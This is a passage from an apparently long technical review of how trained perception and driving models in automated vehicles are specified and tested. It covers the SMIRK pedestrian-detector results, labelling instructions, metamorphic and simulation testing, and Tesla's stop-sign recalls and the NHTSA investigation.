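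Each figure goes through the same 616 scenarios, which vary in speed, direction and distance. The team trained the detector on two men and a woman, and added some images of cylinders as examples of things that are not people. The team used another man and woman for its own tests. Engineers from a company that had not worked on the model ran the final test on a woman in business clothes, the boy and a male construction worker. No figure appears in more than one set.

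### Results by subgroup

The final test contained 208,884 images. The table compares the detector on its own with the detector plus the anomaly check.

| Requirement | Pass mark | Detector alone | With anomaly check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False alarms within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
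| Runs of five images with two or more misses | at most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The largest position error was 12.8 cm, against a limit of 50 cm. During the system tests, the slowest image took 52 milliseconds, against a limit of 100.

Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets every requirement, but on the rule about successive images it passes only under the looser of two limits. The written requirement is 99% of runs, which allows 1% to fail, while the test report uses a limit of 3%. SMIRK's result was 2.3%.

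The "accuracy" figures are also lower than the detection rate, because the team divided by all images, including those without a pedestrian, so even a perfect detector would have scored 96.3%. Within 80 metres, the detector found 99.9% of pedestrians on its own and 98.0% with the anomaly check.

On its own, the detector exceeded the limit on false alarms, with 330 within 80 metres. About half were pyramids and half were children. The anomaly check removed all the pyramids and left 23 false alarms, mostly distant children whose boxes overlapped too little with the true ones. These errors provide little evidence of ghost braking, the hazard the limit is meant to control, because the system would be braking for a real child.

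The anomaly check also raised the number of missed pedestrians within 80 metres from 210 to 2,972. Every additional miss was within 50 metres of the car, and nearly all of them concerned a single figure:

| Group in the final test, all distances | Images | Missed by detector alone | Missed with anomaly check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman in business clothes | 67,569 | 74 | 87 |
| Male construction worker | 67,609 | 54 | 2,600 |
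| Boy | 67,534 | 4,126 | 4,329 |
| Any figure partly outside the picture | 1,031 | 165 | 226 |

Borg and colleagues treat children as the most troublesome group and show that the system meets the pass marks for them. When the detector missed the boy, he was usually more than 80 metres away, where he covers only a few pixels and the requirements don't apply. Within 80 metres, the detector found him 99.4% of the time.

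SMIRK did worse at detecting the construction worker within 50 metres, the range that matters. The published results don't give his miss rate at that range, but the counts allow an estimate. If he appears there as often as the woman, about 29,000 of the images show him, and SMIRK missed him in about 2,600 of them. That is roughly 9%, above the limit of 7%. The autoencoder probably treated him as an anomaly because it had seen only three people, none of them in work clothes. The average over all three figures is 3.2%, well within the limit, but a separate pass mark for each figure would have revealed the problem.

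### Why a per-image detection rate does not settle whether the car brakes

A car gets many chances to detect a pedestrian. At 70 km/h, the radar raises its alarm 78 metres before the collision, and the car needs 24 metres to stop. That leaves 54 metres, which the car covers in 2.8 seconds while taking about 27 images. With a 2% miss rate per image, the chance of missing the pedestrian in all 27 would be 0.02²⁷, or about 10⁻⁴⁶, if the misses were independent.

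Suppose instead that the detector never recognises 2% of pedestrians, because of their clothes, and always recognises the rest. The miss rate per image is still 2%, but the car fails to brake for one pedestrian in 50. A tester therefore can't tell from the per-image rate which of the two cases is closer to how the detector really behaves.

SMIRK's results show that its misses cluster. With the anomaly check on, it missed 2,972 of 152,186 pedestrians within 80 metres, so the miss rate p is 0.0195. If misses were independent, the chance of two or more in a run of five images would be

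1 − (1 − p)⁵ − 5p(1 − p)⁴ ≈ 0.0037

or 0.37%. The testers found 2.3%, about six times as many. This is unsurprising, because successive images a tenth of a second apart show the same person in the same clothes and light.

SMIRK's design adds to the problem. Once the anomaly check rejects an object, that object stays rejected whatever later images show, a rule that Borg and colleagues call "once an anomaly, always an anomaly". If the check rejects the construction worker in the first image after the radar's alarm, he stays rejected in the other 26.

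The five-image rule is a better mark than a per-image rate because it takes account of misses over time, but it counts runs of images rather than people. SMIRK's 3,499 failed runs could be one or two brief lapses in each of the 1,848 simulated walks, after which the car would still brake in time, or they could come from a few dozen walks in which SMIRK missed the person from start to finish. To measure safety, the mark would need to count the encounters in which the car brakes too late.

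The system tests come closer to this because they run the whole braking system. The team defined six properties of an encounter, such as the pedestrian's appearance and the car's speed, which gave 2,430 combinations. It chose 25 of them so that every pair of values occurred together at least once. SMIRK started to brake as soon as the radar raised the alarm in all 25 tests, and it avoided a collision in 23.

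The other two tests also counted as passes, because SMIRK only had to start braking to pass. In one, a pedestrian 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, and the car hit her at 15.99 metres per second. Failing SMIRK for a collision that no car could avoid would be what Li and colleagues call false rejection. But a full second of hard braking slows a car by about 8 metres per second, so the braking must have taken effect very late. The testers measured no delay between the radar's alarm and the brake command, so the delay must have come before the alarm or after the command, and the pass mark doesn't cover either period.

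Four of the 25 tests used the construction worker, and SMIRK braked in all four. It also passed when the testers repeated them with small random changes. If SMIRK failed to recognise him in 9% of encounters, it would still pass eight such tests in a row almost half the time. By the 3/n rule, even 50 successful tests with pedestrians would show only that the failure rate is below about 6%, and only if the testers had drawn the tests at random.

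### What the narrow domain buys and costs

SMIRK's operational design domain is a single-lane country road through green fields, in clear weather with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at constant speed. Borg and colleagues kept the domain this small so that they could finish a whole safety case, which still required 34 pieces of documentation.

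In this domain the team can meet requirements that would be practically impossible to meet elsewhere, such as including every type of pedestrian. The catalogue has eight figures, and the team used all of them. The labels are exact because the program that draws each pedestrian also determines which pixels the figure occupies. Anyone can regenerate the images with the published scripts and repeat the tests.

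This completeness holds only for the catalogue, in which every construction worker is a man and every child is a boy. "Irrespective of appearance" covers everyone on a real road, but the simulator has only eight figures.

The examples of things that aren't pedestrians are poorer still. Nothing appears in the simulated world unless a script puts it there, so SMIRK never encounters a dustbin, a dog or a road sign. The team tested ghost braking with spheres, cubes, cones and pyramids, and SMIRK never braked for any of them. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the results, and that how to specify such examples for simulated data is still an open question. They also gave every shape the same simple radar signature, and more realistic signatures might have changed the system test results.

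They expect the requirements to carry over to real vehicles but data handling to change much more, because people have to decide what each image from a real road shows.

### How a labelling instruction settles a safety question

A labelling instruction is written guidance on what annotators should mark in an image and how. *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* (Peng, Saeeda and colleagues, 2025) works through one for an emergency brake in city traffic, based partly on SMIRK's safety case. In the example, a person on foot is a pedestrian, even when pushing a bicycle or a scooter. A person on a bicycle, e-scooter or skateboard is a rider. The distinction matters because the car predicts where people will go and must brake earlier for someone on a scooter than for someone walking.

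Suppose the instruction had classed people pushing bicycles as riders, and the car had a brake like SMIRK that responds only to pedestrians. Training would teach the detector not to mark such people as pedestrians. The held-out test set would not reveal the problem, because annotators would have labelled it under the same instruction. A detector that ignored everyone pushing a bicycle could score 100%, and the car wouldn't brake for someone like the woman whom the Uber test car killed in Arizona, who was pushing a bicycle.

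Peng and colleagues reduce this risk by treating both classes as road users that the system must detect. Annotators must mark more than 99% of road users, and missed ones are grounds for rejecting the whole batch. The requirement for telling pedestrians from riders is looser, at 95%.

They label wheelchair users as riders and add a separate wheelchair label because wheelchairs move more slowly than bicycles. At least 10% of the data must show wheelchair users. Even with that data, a brake designed to respond only to the "pedestrian" class would ignore wheelchair users, because they are labeled as riders.

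Vague instructions cause a different error. Suppose one doesn't mention people pushing bicycles, and annotators label a share q of them as pedestrians and leave the rest unmarked. If nothing in the images shows which annotator labelled which, the detector can do no better than give all these people the same confidence, c. In the simplest case, the average loss under cross-entropy, the kind of loss function that SMIRK uses, is

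−q ln c − (1 − q) ln(1 − c)

and it is lowest when c = q. If annotators label 60% of them as pedestrians, the detector's confidence settles near 0.6. This is above SMIRK's threshold of 0.448, so SMIRK reports a pedestrian. If they label 40%, the confidence settles near 0.4 and SMIRK misses almost all of them. A disagreement between annotators that looks like random noise can become a systematic failure on the road.

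### Interviews with perception teams

Companies rarely publish anything as detailed as SMIRK's safety case. Even SMIRK's industrial partners were so worried about liability that the team removed most of the record of who had contributed what. Interviews give some idea of how car makers and suppliers handle such instructions.

Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues interviewed 20 people in 19 sessions between September 2024 and February 2025 for *RE for AI in Practice* (2025). The participants came from six companies, including a car maker and suppliers of software and labelled data, and from four research organisations. The researchers chose participants for their experience, coded the transcripts by topic and grouped the codes into themes. They cite earlier work by Heyn and colleagues that found gaps in how the Swedish car industry specifies data.

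The interviewees described five main problems: rare cases that instructions don't cover, ambiguous wording, instructions that keep changing, inconsistencies between teams, and a lack of money and time. Rare cases came up in 16 of the 19 interviews. Teams often discover them during labelling and then amend the instructions. One vague definition in the study left it unclear whether a construction worker counts as a pedestrian. In SMIRK's simulator, the construction worker counted as a pedestrian from the start, but the anomaly check still rejected him in thousands of images.

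An instruction to mark only the visible part of a person also leads to disagreement. If someone stands behind a parked car, one annotator may draw a box around the head and shoulders while another estimates where the feet are. Peng and colleagues would have annotators box the full estimated body, because the car needs the point where the person touches the ground to predict a path. They put reasons like this next to each rule, which addresses a complaint from an interviewee in Saeeda and colleagues' study that annotators sometimes don't know why they are labelling something.

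When a labelling instruction changes, the team has to find and correct the images labelled under the old one. Suppose version 1 classed people pushing bicycles as riders and version 2 classes them as pedestrians. If the team relabels only new images, the training set will contain both labels, just as it might if the instruction were vague. One interviewee's team could not trace which version of the labels had caused which problem. Another interviewee said that repairing labelling errors caused by tight budgets costs three times as much as doing the work properly the first time. Peng and colleagues propose recording the version with every batch and retraining all annotators after a major change.

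The test set needs relabelling too. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (Alenezi, 2026), a paper on software development in general, defines a specification for a trained system as a set of test data, a set of measures and a threshold for each measure. By that definition, a new labelling instruction changes the specification even if every threshold stays the same, so a detection rate of 98% under version 1 is not comparable with 98% under version 2.

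The interviewees' belief that poor instructions lead to poor detectors is plausible, but the study didn't measure any detector before and after a change. Peng and colleagues checked their own method against a list of 18 known types of labelling error and judged that it addresses at least one cause of each, but they have not yet tried it in a working labelling project.

### When written requirements fall behind the system

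Requirements other than labelling instructions also change during development. For *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, Saeeda and Abraham (2026) interviewed 13 practitioners and three researchers for about an hour each between March and June 2025. They count 13 companies, but their list of participants includes only 11. Like the earlier study, theirs analyses the themes in what people said.

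Saeeda and Abraham use the term "requirements debt" for incomplete, ambiguous, inconsistent or outdated requirements that a team leaves uncorrected. Leaving them saves time at first but makes later work harder. In the perception teams they studied, much of this debt arises because models and sensors change faster than the documents. For example, a team might retrain a detector or add a function that predicts where pedestrians will walk, while the written requirements still describe the old system. They call this growing mismatch "semantic drift".

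They also describe a validation backlog, in which new software arrives faster than engineers can check it. Changing SMIRK's camera would alter the images both networks receive, so the team would have to generate new images, retrain both networks, choose new thresholds and repeat every test. A company that releases software every few weeks can easily postpone some of that work, and its test reports then describe a system that is no longer on the road.

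Saeeda and Abraham report two ways of judging a new version. One interviewee, a machine learning engineer, would accept worse results in one area for a more important improvement in another. Another estimates accuracy in every scenario and judges the version by the worst result. SMIRK's anomaly check passes by the first standard if avoiding ghost braking matters more than the additional misses. The second standard uses SMIRK's result for pedestrians partly outside the picture, whom it missed in about 22% of images.

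## Testing trained vision models against partial rules

Both ways of judging a new version need images that people have labelled. But a tester can check some rules without knowing the right answer for any particular image, such as the rule that a traffic light cannot be red and green at once. These rules are called partial specifications, and researchers have tested trained models against several forms of them.

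### Rules about which labels go together

ROAD is a set of 22 videos of road scenes, each about eight minutes long. Annotators drew boxes around road users and traffic lights and gave each box labels from a list of 41, which covers ten kinds of agent, 19 actions and 12 locations. Someone wheeling a bicycle along the kerb might be labelled "pedestrian", "push object" and "left pavement". *ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022) added 243 rules about which labels a box may have.

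Of these rules, 214 state that two labels exclude each other. For example, a car cannot be a bus, and nothing can indicate left and right at once. Others are conditional, such as the rule that anything with the label "crossing" must be a pedestrian or a cyclist. Two rules require every box to contain an agent and every agent except a traffic light to have a location. The 41 labels allow 2⁴¹ combinations, or about 2.2 trillion. The rules permit 4,985,868 of them, roughly one in 440,000.

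Giunchiglia and colleagues trained six video models on ROAD and counted how often their output broke the rules. Each model gives every label a confidence between 0 and 1 and outputs the labels above a threshold. At every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, more than 90% of the outputs broke at least one rule. All six models sometimes labelled the same light both red and green. *Machine Learning with Requirements* (Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues, 2023) shows one of the models labelling a traffic light red and, one frame later, labelling the same light both red and green.

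The 90% probably overstates how often the models contradicted themselves. A box with no label above the threshold breaks exactly two rules, because it has neither an agent nor a location. The average output broke about two, and the share of outputs with a violation reached 99% at the highest threshold, where the fewest labels pass. Many of the violations may therefore come from boxes the models left unlabeled, which is a different problem for the car from labeling a light both red and green.

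The team then tried to build the rules into training. Training works by small numerical adjustments, so it needs to know how badly an output breaks a rule, and fuzzy logic provides such a measure. Suppose a model gives "red" 0.9 and "green" 0.6. One version of fuzzy logic scores the rule against having both as 1 − 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.46, where 1 means fully satisfied. The team added a penalty to the loss function:

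α × Σ (1 − t(rᵢ))

Here t(rᵢ) is the score for rule i, the sum runs over all 243 rules, and α sets how much the rules count. The team tried three versions of fuzzy logic on each model and scored the results at two levels of strictness. In 11 of the 12 comparisons, at least one version beat the original model, but the number of outputs that broke a rule did not fall significantly. A follow-up paper, *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024), uses the same labels and rules. T-norms are the formulas that fuzzy logic uses for "and".

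Another method corrects the model's output without changing the model. In about a thousandth of a second, a solver finds a permitted set of labels close to the one the model reported, so the corrected output never breaks a rule. The simplest version changes as few labels as possible, and it made all six models less accurate. One possible reason is that, under the rules, the smallest correction to a box with no labels is to call it a traffic light. That label needs no other, whereas any other agent also needs an action and a location.

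A better version favours keeping labels that the model usually gets right and is confident about. In the example above, if the model is equally reliable on both colours, the solver drops "green" because 0.6 is lower than 0.9. This version never made a model less accurate. The best result came from combining it with the penalty in training, which raised one model's average precision from 30.78 to 31.81 out of 100. Average precision rises when a model finds labelled events and falls when it makes false reports. That model now satisfied all 243 rules but was still wrong much of the time, because a wrong label can satisfy the rules, as when a model reports a red light only as green.

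Some of the rules are also doubtful. Giunchiglia and colleagues kept a rule only if every label in the dataset obeyed it. They kept "A cyclist cannot brake" because no annotator had given a cyclist the label "brake", which the instructions connect with brake lights. They dropped the rule that nothing can move towards the car and away from it at once, because some incorrect labels broke it. Another rule forbids a light to be red and amber together. British traffic lights show red and amber together before they turn green, so a model that read one correctly would break the rule.

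The 2023 paper proposes writing the requirements before collecting data. If a rule and a label then conflict, someone looks at the image, because either could be wrong. The paper also points out that it is odd to train a model on labels known to be wrong and then correct its output for agreeing with them.

### Comparing two versions of the same image

Metamorphic testing uses rules about pairs of outputs, and Salay and Czarnecki's invariants are one kind of such rule. *DeepRoad* (2018) explains the method with the sine function. A tester may not know the sine of 1.3, but does know that sin(−1.3) must equal −sin(1.3), and that adding 2π to the input must not change the output. If a program breaks either rule, it has a fault, although the tester can't tell which of the two values is wrong.

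For a driving model, the pair can be a camera image and a slightly darker copy. Suppose the model steers 3 degrees left for the original and 9 degrees right for the copy. The road is the same in both, so at least one angle is wrong, and the tester can tell this without knowing the correct one. A car can take the same bend safely at slightly different angles, so the tester has to decide how large a difference counts as a fault.

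*DeepTest* (2017), an early study of this kind, shows how much depends on that decision. It tested three neural networks that had placed second, third and sixth in a steering contest run by the online school Udacity. The testers blurred, brightened, shifted and rotated road images, and added artificial rain and fog. An altered image counted as a fault if the model broke this rule:

(θ̂ − θₜ)² ≤ λ × MSE

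Here θ̂ is the human steering label for the original image, θₜ is the model's angle for the altered one, and MSE is the model's mean squared error on the original images. The tester chooses λ. The rule needs a label for the original, but nobody has to label the altered copies. The number of faults across the three models varied enormously with λ:

| λ | Simple changes, such as blur or brightness | Fog | Rain |
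|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23,391 | 9,018 | 6,133 |
| 5 | 330 | 4,448 | 741 |
| 10 | 3 | 2,801 | 63 |

The study found 6,339 faults with λ = 5, including 820 from a search that combined several changes. The testers checked these faults by hand and judged 130 to be false alarms. Still, no fact about roads or cars justifies setting λ to 5, and with λ = 10 the simple changes would have revealed almost no faults.

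The rule is also looser for worse models, because the tolerance grows with the model's error. The study expresses steering angles as fractions of the 25-degree maximum. The model called Chauffeur has a published error of 0.06, so λ = 5 allows a deviation of √(5 × 0.06) ≈ 0.55, or about 14 degrees. The model called Epoch has a published error of 0.10, so it may deviate by about 18 degrees.

The testers also filtered the simple changes. Turning an image by 30 degrees can change the correct steering angle, so they left out any change that raised a model's average error too far above its error on the original images. This removes unfair tests, but it also removes any harmless change that the model handles badly on most images. The testers did not apply this filter to rain and fog, which may partly explain why fog produced so many more faults.

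Retraining Epoch on some of the artificial rain and fog images reduced its error on held-out foggy images from 0.18 to 0.10, the same as its original error on clear images. The fog came from Photoshop filters, though, and real fog hides distant objects more than near ones.

Early in 2018, testers tried metamorphic testing on Apollo, software from the Chinese company Baidu that was already driving real cars. Apollo finds obstacles in the cloud of points that a lidar sensor measures around the car. It first discards points outside the drivable area, so adding a few stray points there, as dust or an insect might, should never make an obstacle on the road disappear. The testers took 1,000 frames of Baidu's recordings, added points at random outside the drivable area, and counted the obstacles again.

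| Points added | Frames in which Apollo found fewer obstacles |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2.7% |
| 100 | 12.1% |
| 1,000 | 33.5% |

A frame normally had more than 100,000 points, so adding even 1,000 increased the total by less than 1%. In one frame, ten extra points were enough to make the software miss a pedestrian. The testers reported the fault to Baidu on 10 March 2018, eight days before the Uber test car, which ran different software, killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Baidu's team confirmed the fault on 19 March and suggested adding such altered frames to the training data.

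The test compared only the number of obstacles, so it would miss an error if one obstacle disappeared from a frame and a false one took its place. It also left out the stage of Apollo that tracks obstacles from frame to frame, which might retain a pedestrian who went undetected in a single frame. The percentages therefore don't show how often a car would have failed to brake.

*Metamorphic Testing Harness for the Baidu Apollo Perception-Camera Module* (Zhang, Towey and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar weakness in Apollo's camera software. Changing the brightness in parts of a driving scene made the software detect obstacles inconsistently.

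### Human viewers as the reference

Salay and Czarnecki's rule about snow needed a precondition that the person is still visible, and metamorphic tests need a similar precondition. A little frost on a lens is harmless, but enough of it hides the road, so the tester has to decide how much is too much. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu and colleagues (2022), including Salay and Czarnecki, measured that limit for human viewers.

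They began with 50 ways of altering an image from two software libraries. They used a catalogue of known hazards for computer vision to find the 45 that could matter for safety. They then dropped those that could not vary smoothly from slight to severe, and kept one for each remaining hazard they chose to cover. This left eight, including frost, brightness, blur and grainy noise.

The settings of these tools are not comparable, because brightening a dark picture can help a viewer while brightening a pale one washes it out. Hu and colleagues therefore needed a common scale for how much an image has changed to the eye. They used a published measure called VIF, which compares an altered image with its original and gives 1 if the quality is the same:

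Δᵥ = 1 − VIF

If the change is invisible or improves the picture, Δᵥ is 0. At values close to 1, almost nothing of the original remains.

About 2,000 people recruited online then looked at images for a fifth of a second each and said whether there was a car. Nobody saw two versions of the same picture. Five people judged every image, which gave 40,000 answers for altered images and as many for the originals. For each kind of change, Hu and colleagues sorted the images by Δᵥ and looked for the point t at which the viewers' accuracy fell significantly below their accuracy on the originals. For frost, t was 0.84. The requirement for a model is then:

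accuracy on altered images with Δᵥ ≤ t  ≥  accuracy on the original images

A second requirement concerns whether the model keeps its answer, right or wrong, when the image changes. Its limit comes from the point at which people begin to change their own answers, which was 0.91 for frost. Testing this requirement doesn't require labels on the test images.

A model can do well on one requirement and badly on the other. If frost makes a model miss a car it had recognised but recognise another it had missed, its accuracy stays the same even though two of its answers have changed. Under image compression, one of the models that Hu and colleagues tested ranked second of seven on the accuracy requirement and last on keeping its answers.

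None of the 13 models they tested met the requirements with 95% confidence. To pass on accuracy, a model needs

d + 1.645 × σ ≤ 0

where d is its accuracy on the originals minus its accuracy on the altered images, and σ is the uncertainty in that difference. For ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, and grainy noise, d was 0.0045 and σ was 0.0061. The sum is 0.0145, so it failed.

But the uncertainty contributes 0.0100 of that sum, so to pass, a model would have to be a full percentage point more accurate on noisy images than on clean ones. ResNet50 couldn't do this because it already recognised 99.5% of the clean images correctly. Its failure shows mainly that the test was too small to prove a pass. Other failures were much clearer. On a collection of very small images, one model's accuracy fell from 99.4% to 91.3% when the contrast changed by amounts that people tolerated.

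The requirement is also purely relative. In an example from Hu and colleagues, a classifier passes even though it gets one image in three right both before and after a change in brightness. A team would need a separate pass mark for accuracy on clear images, which the experiment doesn't provide.

The limits should be reused with care. When Hu and colleagues recalculated them from random subsets of 60% of their images, the results were similar. On the collection of very small images, however, the limit for frost fell from 0.84 to 0.61, so a team with a different camera would have to run its own experiment. The viewers also saw each image for only a fifth of a second, to keep the comparison with a machine fair. A driver who watches a car approach for three seconds can probably see through more frost than that, so the limits may be too lenient. And the viewers only had to say whether there was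 a car somewhere in the picture, whereas a braking system needs to locate it. The human driver models that serve as pass marks for motorway cut-ins also use people as the standard.

### Letting a requirement direct the search

All these tests start from images that somebody has already collected. A simulator can also look for trouble, provided the requirement is precise enough for a program to check. Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2019), in *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*, write requirements in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how things change over time. One of their examples is that the car must correctly classify another road user within one second after the lidar can first see it. In simplified notation:

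always (visible → eventually within 1 s: correctly classified)

After each simulated drive, a program calculates how close the car came to breaking the requirement. It then changes the scenario, for example by altering another vehicle's path, to bring the car closer to breaking it, and repeats the process until the car does so or time runs out. For properties that can't be changed by degrees, such as vehicle model or type of road sign, the method picks combinations that cover the possible values efficiently, much as SMIRK's testers chose their 25 tests.

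In a simple example, a car with adaptive cruise control follows another car. The search can vary how the driver in front accelerates and brakes, and when that driver switches between normal and sport mode. Tuncali and colleagues show one pattern of driving in which the following car hits the one ahead.

The search tests the whole car, so it can identify which detection errors matter for safety, unlike SMIRK's rate of misses per image. Tuncali and colleagues can specify both a sensor failure and a crash, then search for scenarios in which the failure leads to the crash.

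Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, apply a similar search to a simulated braking system with a trained pedestrian detector. Their grammar lists who can appear in a scene, what they can be doing and in what conditions. A program combines these elements at random, keeps the more promising scenarios and varies them further. It found cases in which the car failed to brake properly for children, for people crossing from left to right, and in bad weather.

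Bennaceur and colleagues count a failure only if the scenario lies within the operational design domain. They treat a failure in extreme fog, for instance, as a sign that nobody had stated the domain's limits clearly enough. For failures that do count, a team can change the system, make the requirement more precise, or state a previously unstated assumption about the roads. Changing the domain's limits is sometimes right, but it is also the easiest way to avoid counting a failure, like dropping the hidden pedestrians from a test after seeing the score. If the team writes down the new limit, a reviewer can at least object to it.

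They do not claim that the search finds every failure. It can only combine what is in the grammar, and their main experiments varied the pedestrian's size and clothing and the weather, so a wheelchair would never appear. A detector that misses every wheelchair user would also do well in the other tests, because it produces no labels for them that could violate a rule, and it misses them whether the image is bright, dark or frosted. A model that breaks a sound rule has a fault, but passing the tests only shows that no violation was found of the rules somebody wrote.

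## Stop signs: what a system learns from drivers who do not stop

The law already requires drivers to come to a complete stop at the line of a stop sign, even if nobody else is near. A tester can check this easily, because the car's speed must reach zero before it crosses the line. But a model trained on recorded driving learns from what drivers did, and many drivers slow down, look both ways and roll through.

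### How a model copies a habit

In imitation learning, a model is trained on recordings of human driving. Each example pairs the car's sensor data with what the driver did over the next few seconds, and training brings the model's predictions closer to the driver's actions. This process does not require anyone to check whether the driver obeyed the law.

Suppose 100 drivers reach the same empty junction. Ninety-five cross the line at 3 metres per second, a jogging pace, and five stop. A model that predicts a single speed a, and is trained to minimise the squared error, minimises

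Σ (vᵢ − a)²

where vᵢ is the speed of driver i. The sum is lowest when a is the average, (95 × 3 + 5 × 0) / 100 = 2.85 metres per second. If another 100 drivers behave in the same way, three possible models score as follows on the held-out drives:

| Model | Speed at the line | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts the average | 2.85 m/s | 0.43 |
| Predicts the most common speed | 3 m/s | 0.45 |
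| Always stops | 0 m/s | 8.55 |

The only model that obeys the law has an error 20 times as large as the best one. More recordings of the same kind don't help, because the average across 100 million such drivers is still 2.85.

Averaging has another well-known drawback. If half the drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the average path goes straight into it. Developers therefore often use models that give a probability to each possible action. In the stop-sign case, such a model would learn to give a 95% probability to rolling through and 5% to stopping. The car would then stop one time in twenty if it picked its action at random with those probabilities, and never if it always took the most likely action.

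The usual score for these models is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to what the driver did, and lower is better. The model that copies the drivers scores 0.20, and one that stops 99 times in 100 scores 4.38. A model does better on both kinds of score by copying the drivers' habit of not stopping, so neither can be used as a pass mark for obeying stop signs.

A model with more information could copy drivers' habits at stop signs in more detail. If drivers stop fully when a police car is parked at the corner, a model that imitates them well learns to stop fully when it detects one.

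### Tesla's programmed rolling stop

The best-known case of a driving system rolling through stop signs had a different cause. In early 2022, Tesla recalled 53,822 cars in the United States because its Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta software could cross junctions without stopping. Despite its name, FSD was a driver assistance system that drivers had to supervise.

Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022), which the company filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, describes "rolling stop" as a function designed to do this. It worked only at junctions where every road has a stop sign, and only if seven conditions held:

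- The driver had enabled it in the settings.
- The car was approaching an all-way stop.
- It was travelling below 5.6 mph, or 2.5 metres per second.
- The system detected no relevant moving cars nearby.
- It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists.
- Visibility was sufficient.
- Every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

If any condition was not met, the car was supposed to stop completely. The user setting, the speed limit given to one decimal place and the list of conditions suggest that people specified this function. Trained models may well have detected the cars and pedestrians, but the decision to roll through did not come from imitating drivers.

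In V model terms, the function could have passed verification, because a tester can check each condition and confirm that the car rolls only when all seven hold. It failed validation because the requirement itself contradicted traffic law. The wording also left gaps. Taken literally, it would have allowed a roll while another car waited at a different stop line, because the waiting car wasn't moving, even though it might have been about to set off.

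Tesla introduced the rolling-stop function in October 2020. It met with NHTSA on 10 and 19 January 2022 and decided on the recall on 20 January. It knew of no crashes or injuries connected with the function. Tesla issued a software release that switched the function off, which was possible because the behaviour was a separate function. Engineers cannot remove a learned habit so directly, because no single part of the network contains it.

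A year later, Tesla recalled all 362,758 vehicles with FSD Beta. Fortune (2023) reported that the regulator's examples of unsafe behaviour at junctions again included not coming to a complete stop. Switching off the 2020 function had therefore not ensured that the cars always stopped fully. But Tesla had not yet released its end-to-end driving software, so this recall is weak evidence that the system learned the habit from drivers.

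### Selecting the drivers who stop

Tesla demonstrated version 12 of FSD in August 2023 and released it widely in 2024. This version used an end-to-end model. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, drove the car during a live video and said that it had no line of code for stopping at stop signs. He also said that about 0.5% of human drivers stop completely. Tesla did not publish the count behind that figure, so outsiders cannot check which junctions it covers or what counted as a stop. If the figure is right, a million recorded arrivals at stop signs would include about 5,000 complete stops.

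Tesla chose which drivers its model would copy. Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) describes workers, many of them in Buffalo, New York, who graded video clips of customers' driving. Musk told them to look for clips of people driving as a five-star Uber driver would, and Tesla trained the model on those clips. For stop signs, Tesla had to find the rare drivers who had stopped.

The toy example shows why a team would have to discard the other drivers instead of merely giving the lawful ones more weight. If each full stop counts w times as much as a rolling one, a model that copies the probabilities stops with probability

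5w / (95 + 5w)

For the car to stop 99 times in 100, w, the weight given to each full stop relative to each rolling stop, must be 1,881. With Musk's figure of 0.5% for the share of drivers who stop fully, w must be almost 20,000. Discarding every rolling stop leaves only drivers who stopped, so the average speed at the stop sign falls to zero.

To discard clips of drivers who do not stop, someone must first define a stop. A filter might keep a clip only if the wheels stood still within 2 metres before the line. That rule is a written requirement, but it applies to the training set and does not control the car on the road. The model still has to recognise the sign and apply what it learned at junctions that look different from those in the clips.

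Selection can also distort the examples. Suppose four of the five drivers who stopped did so because another car was crossing. The selected clips would then show mostly busy junctions, leaving the model few examples of a full stop at an empty one. The model may also have thousands of clips from give-way junctions, where drivers may lawfully roll through if the road is clear. At an empty junction with a stop sign, it could follow whichever examples the scene more closely resembles. To prevent this, the team would have to specify how many full stops the data must contain at empty junctions, at night and with partly hidden signs, so it would again face the problem of listing every case that matters.

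### The federal investigation

On 7 October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into traffic-law violations by Tesla cars with FSD engaged. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the document that opened the investigation, covers an estimated 2,882,566 vehicles. It lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 injuries and no deaths.

Most of the reports concern red lights and lanes. In six crashes, a Tesla approached a red light, entered the junction and hit or was hit by another vehicle. At least some of the cars had stopped completely first. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA understands that Tesla has since dealt with the problem there. Other reports describe cars entering opposing lanes or going straight from a lane marked for turning only.

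Imitation of a common habit does not explain these incidents well. Many drivers roll through stop signs, but few stop at a red light and then drive into the junction while it is still red. The model may have misread the light, followed a signal meant for another lane, or reacted to a neighbouring car that moved off. The investigation also covers all versions of FSD, including those that predate the end-to-end model, so the total count does not show which design caused the errors.

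NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01*, a letter of 3 December 2025, asks Tesla for evidence that could distinguish between these explanations. By then NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and four media reports. For each crash, the letter requests a timeline that starts 30 seconds before the first violation and records how the system classified the signals and signs, whether it classified them correctly, and what it planned to do. Perception failed if the system classified a red light as green, but if it classified the light correctly and still planned to go, the fault lies in how it chose its actions.

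The letter also covers Tesla's "Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control" feature and requests the criteria Tesla used in its tests, with their values. These would show whether Tesla had a pass mark for obeying traffic law and, if so, how strict it was. The letter also requests the number of miles drivers covered with FSD engaged, which is needed to convert the 58 incidents into a rate.

FSD is a Level 2 system, so the driver remains responsible for obeying the law. NHTSA therefore asks whether an attentive driver could have intervened in time. A driver who expects the car to wait at a red light may have only a moment to react if it starts moving.

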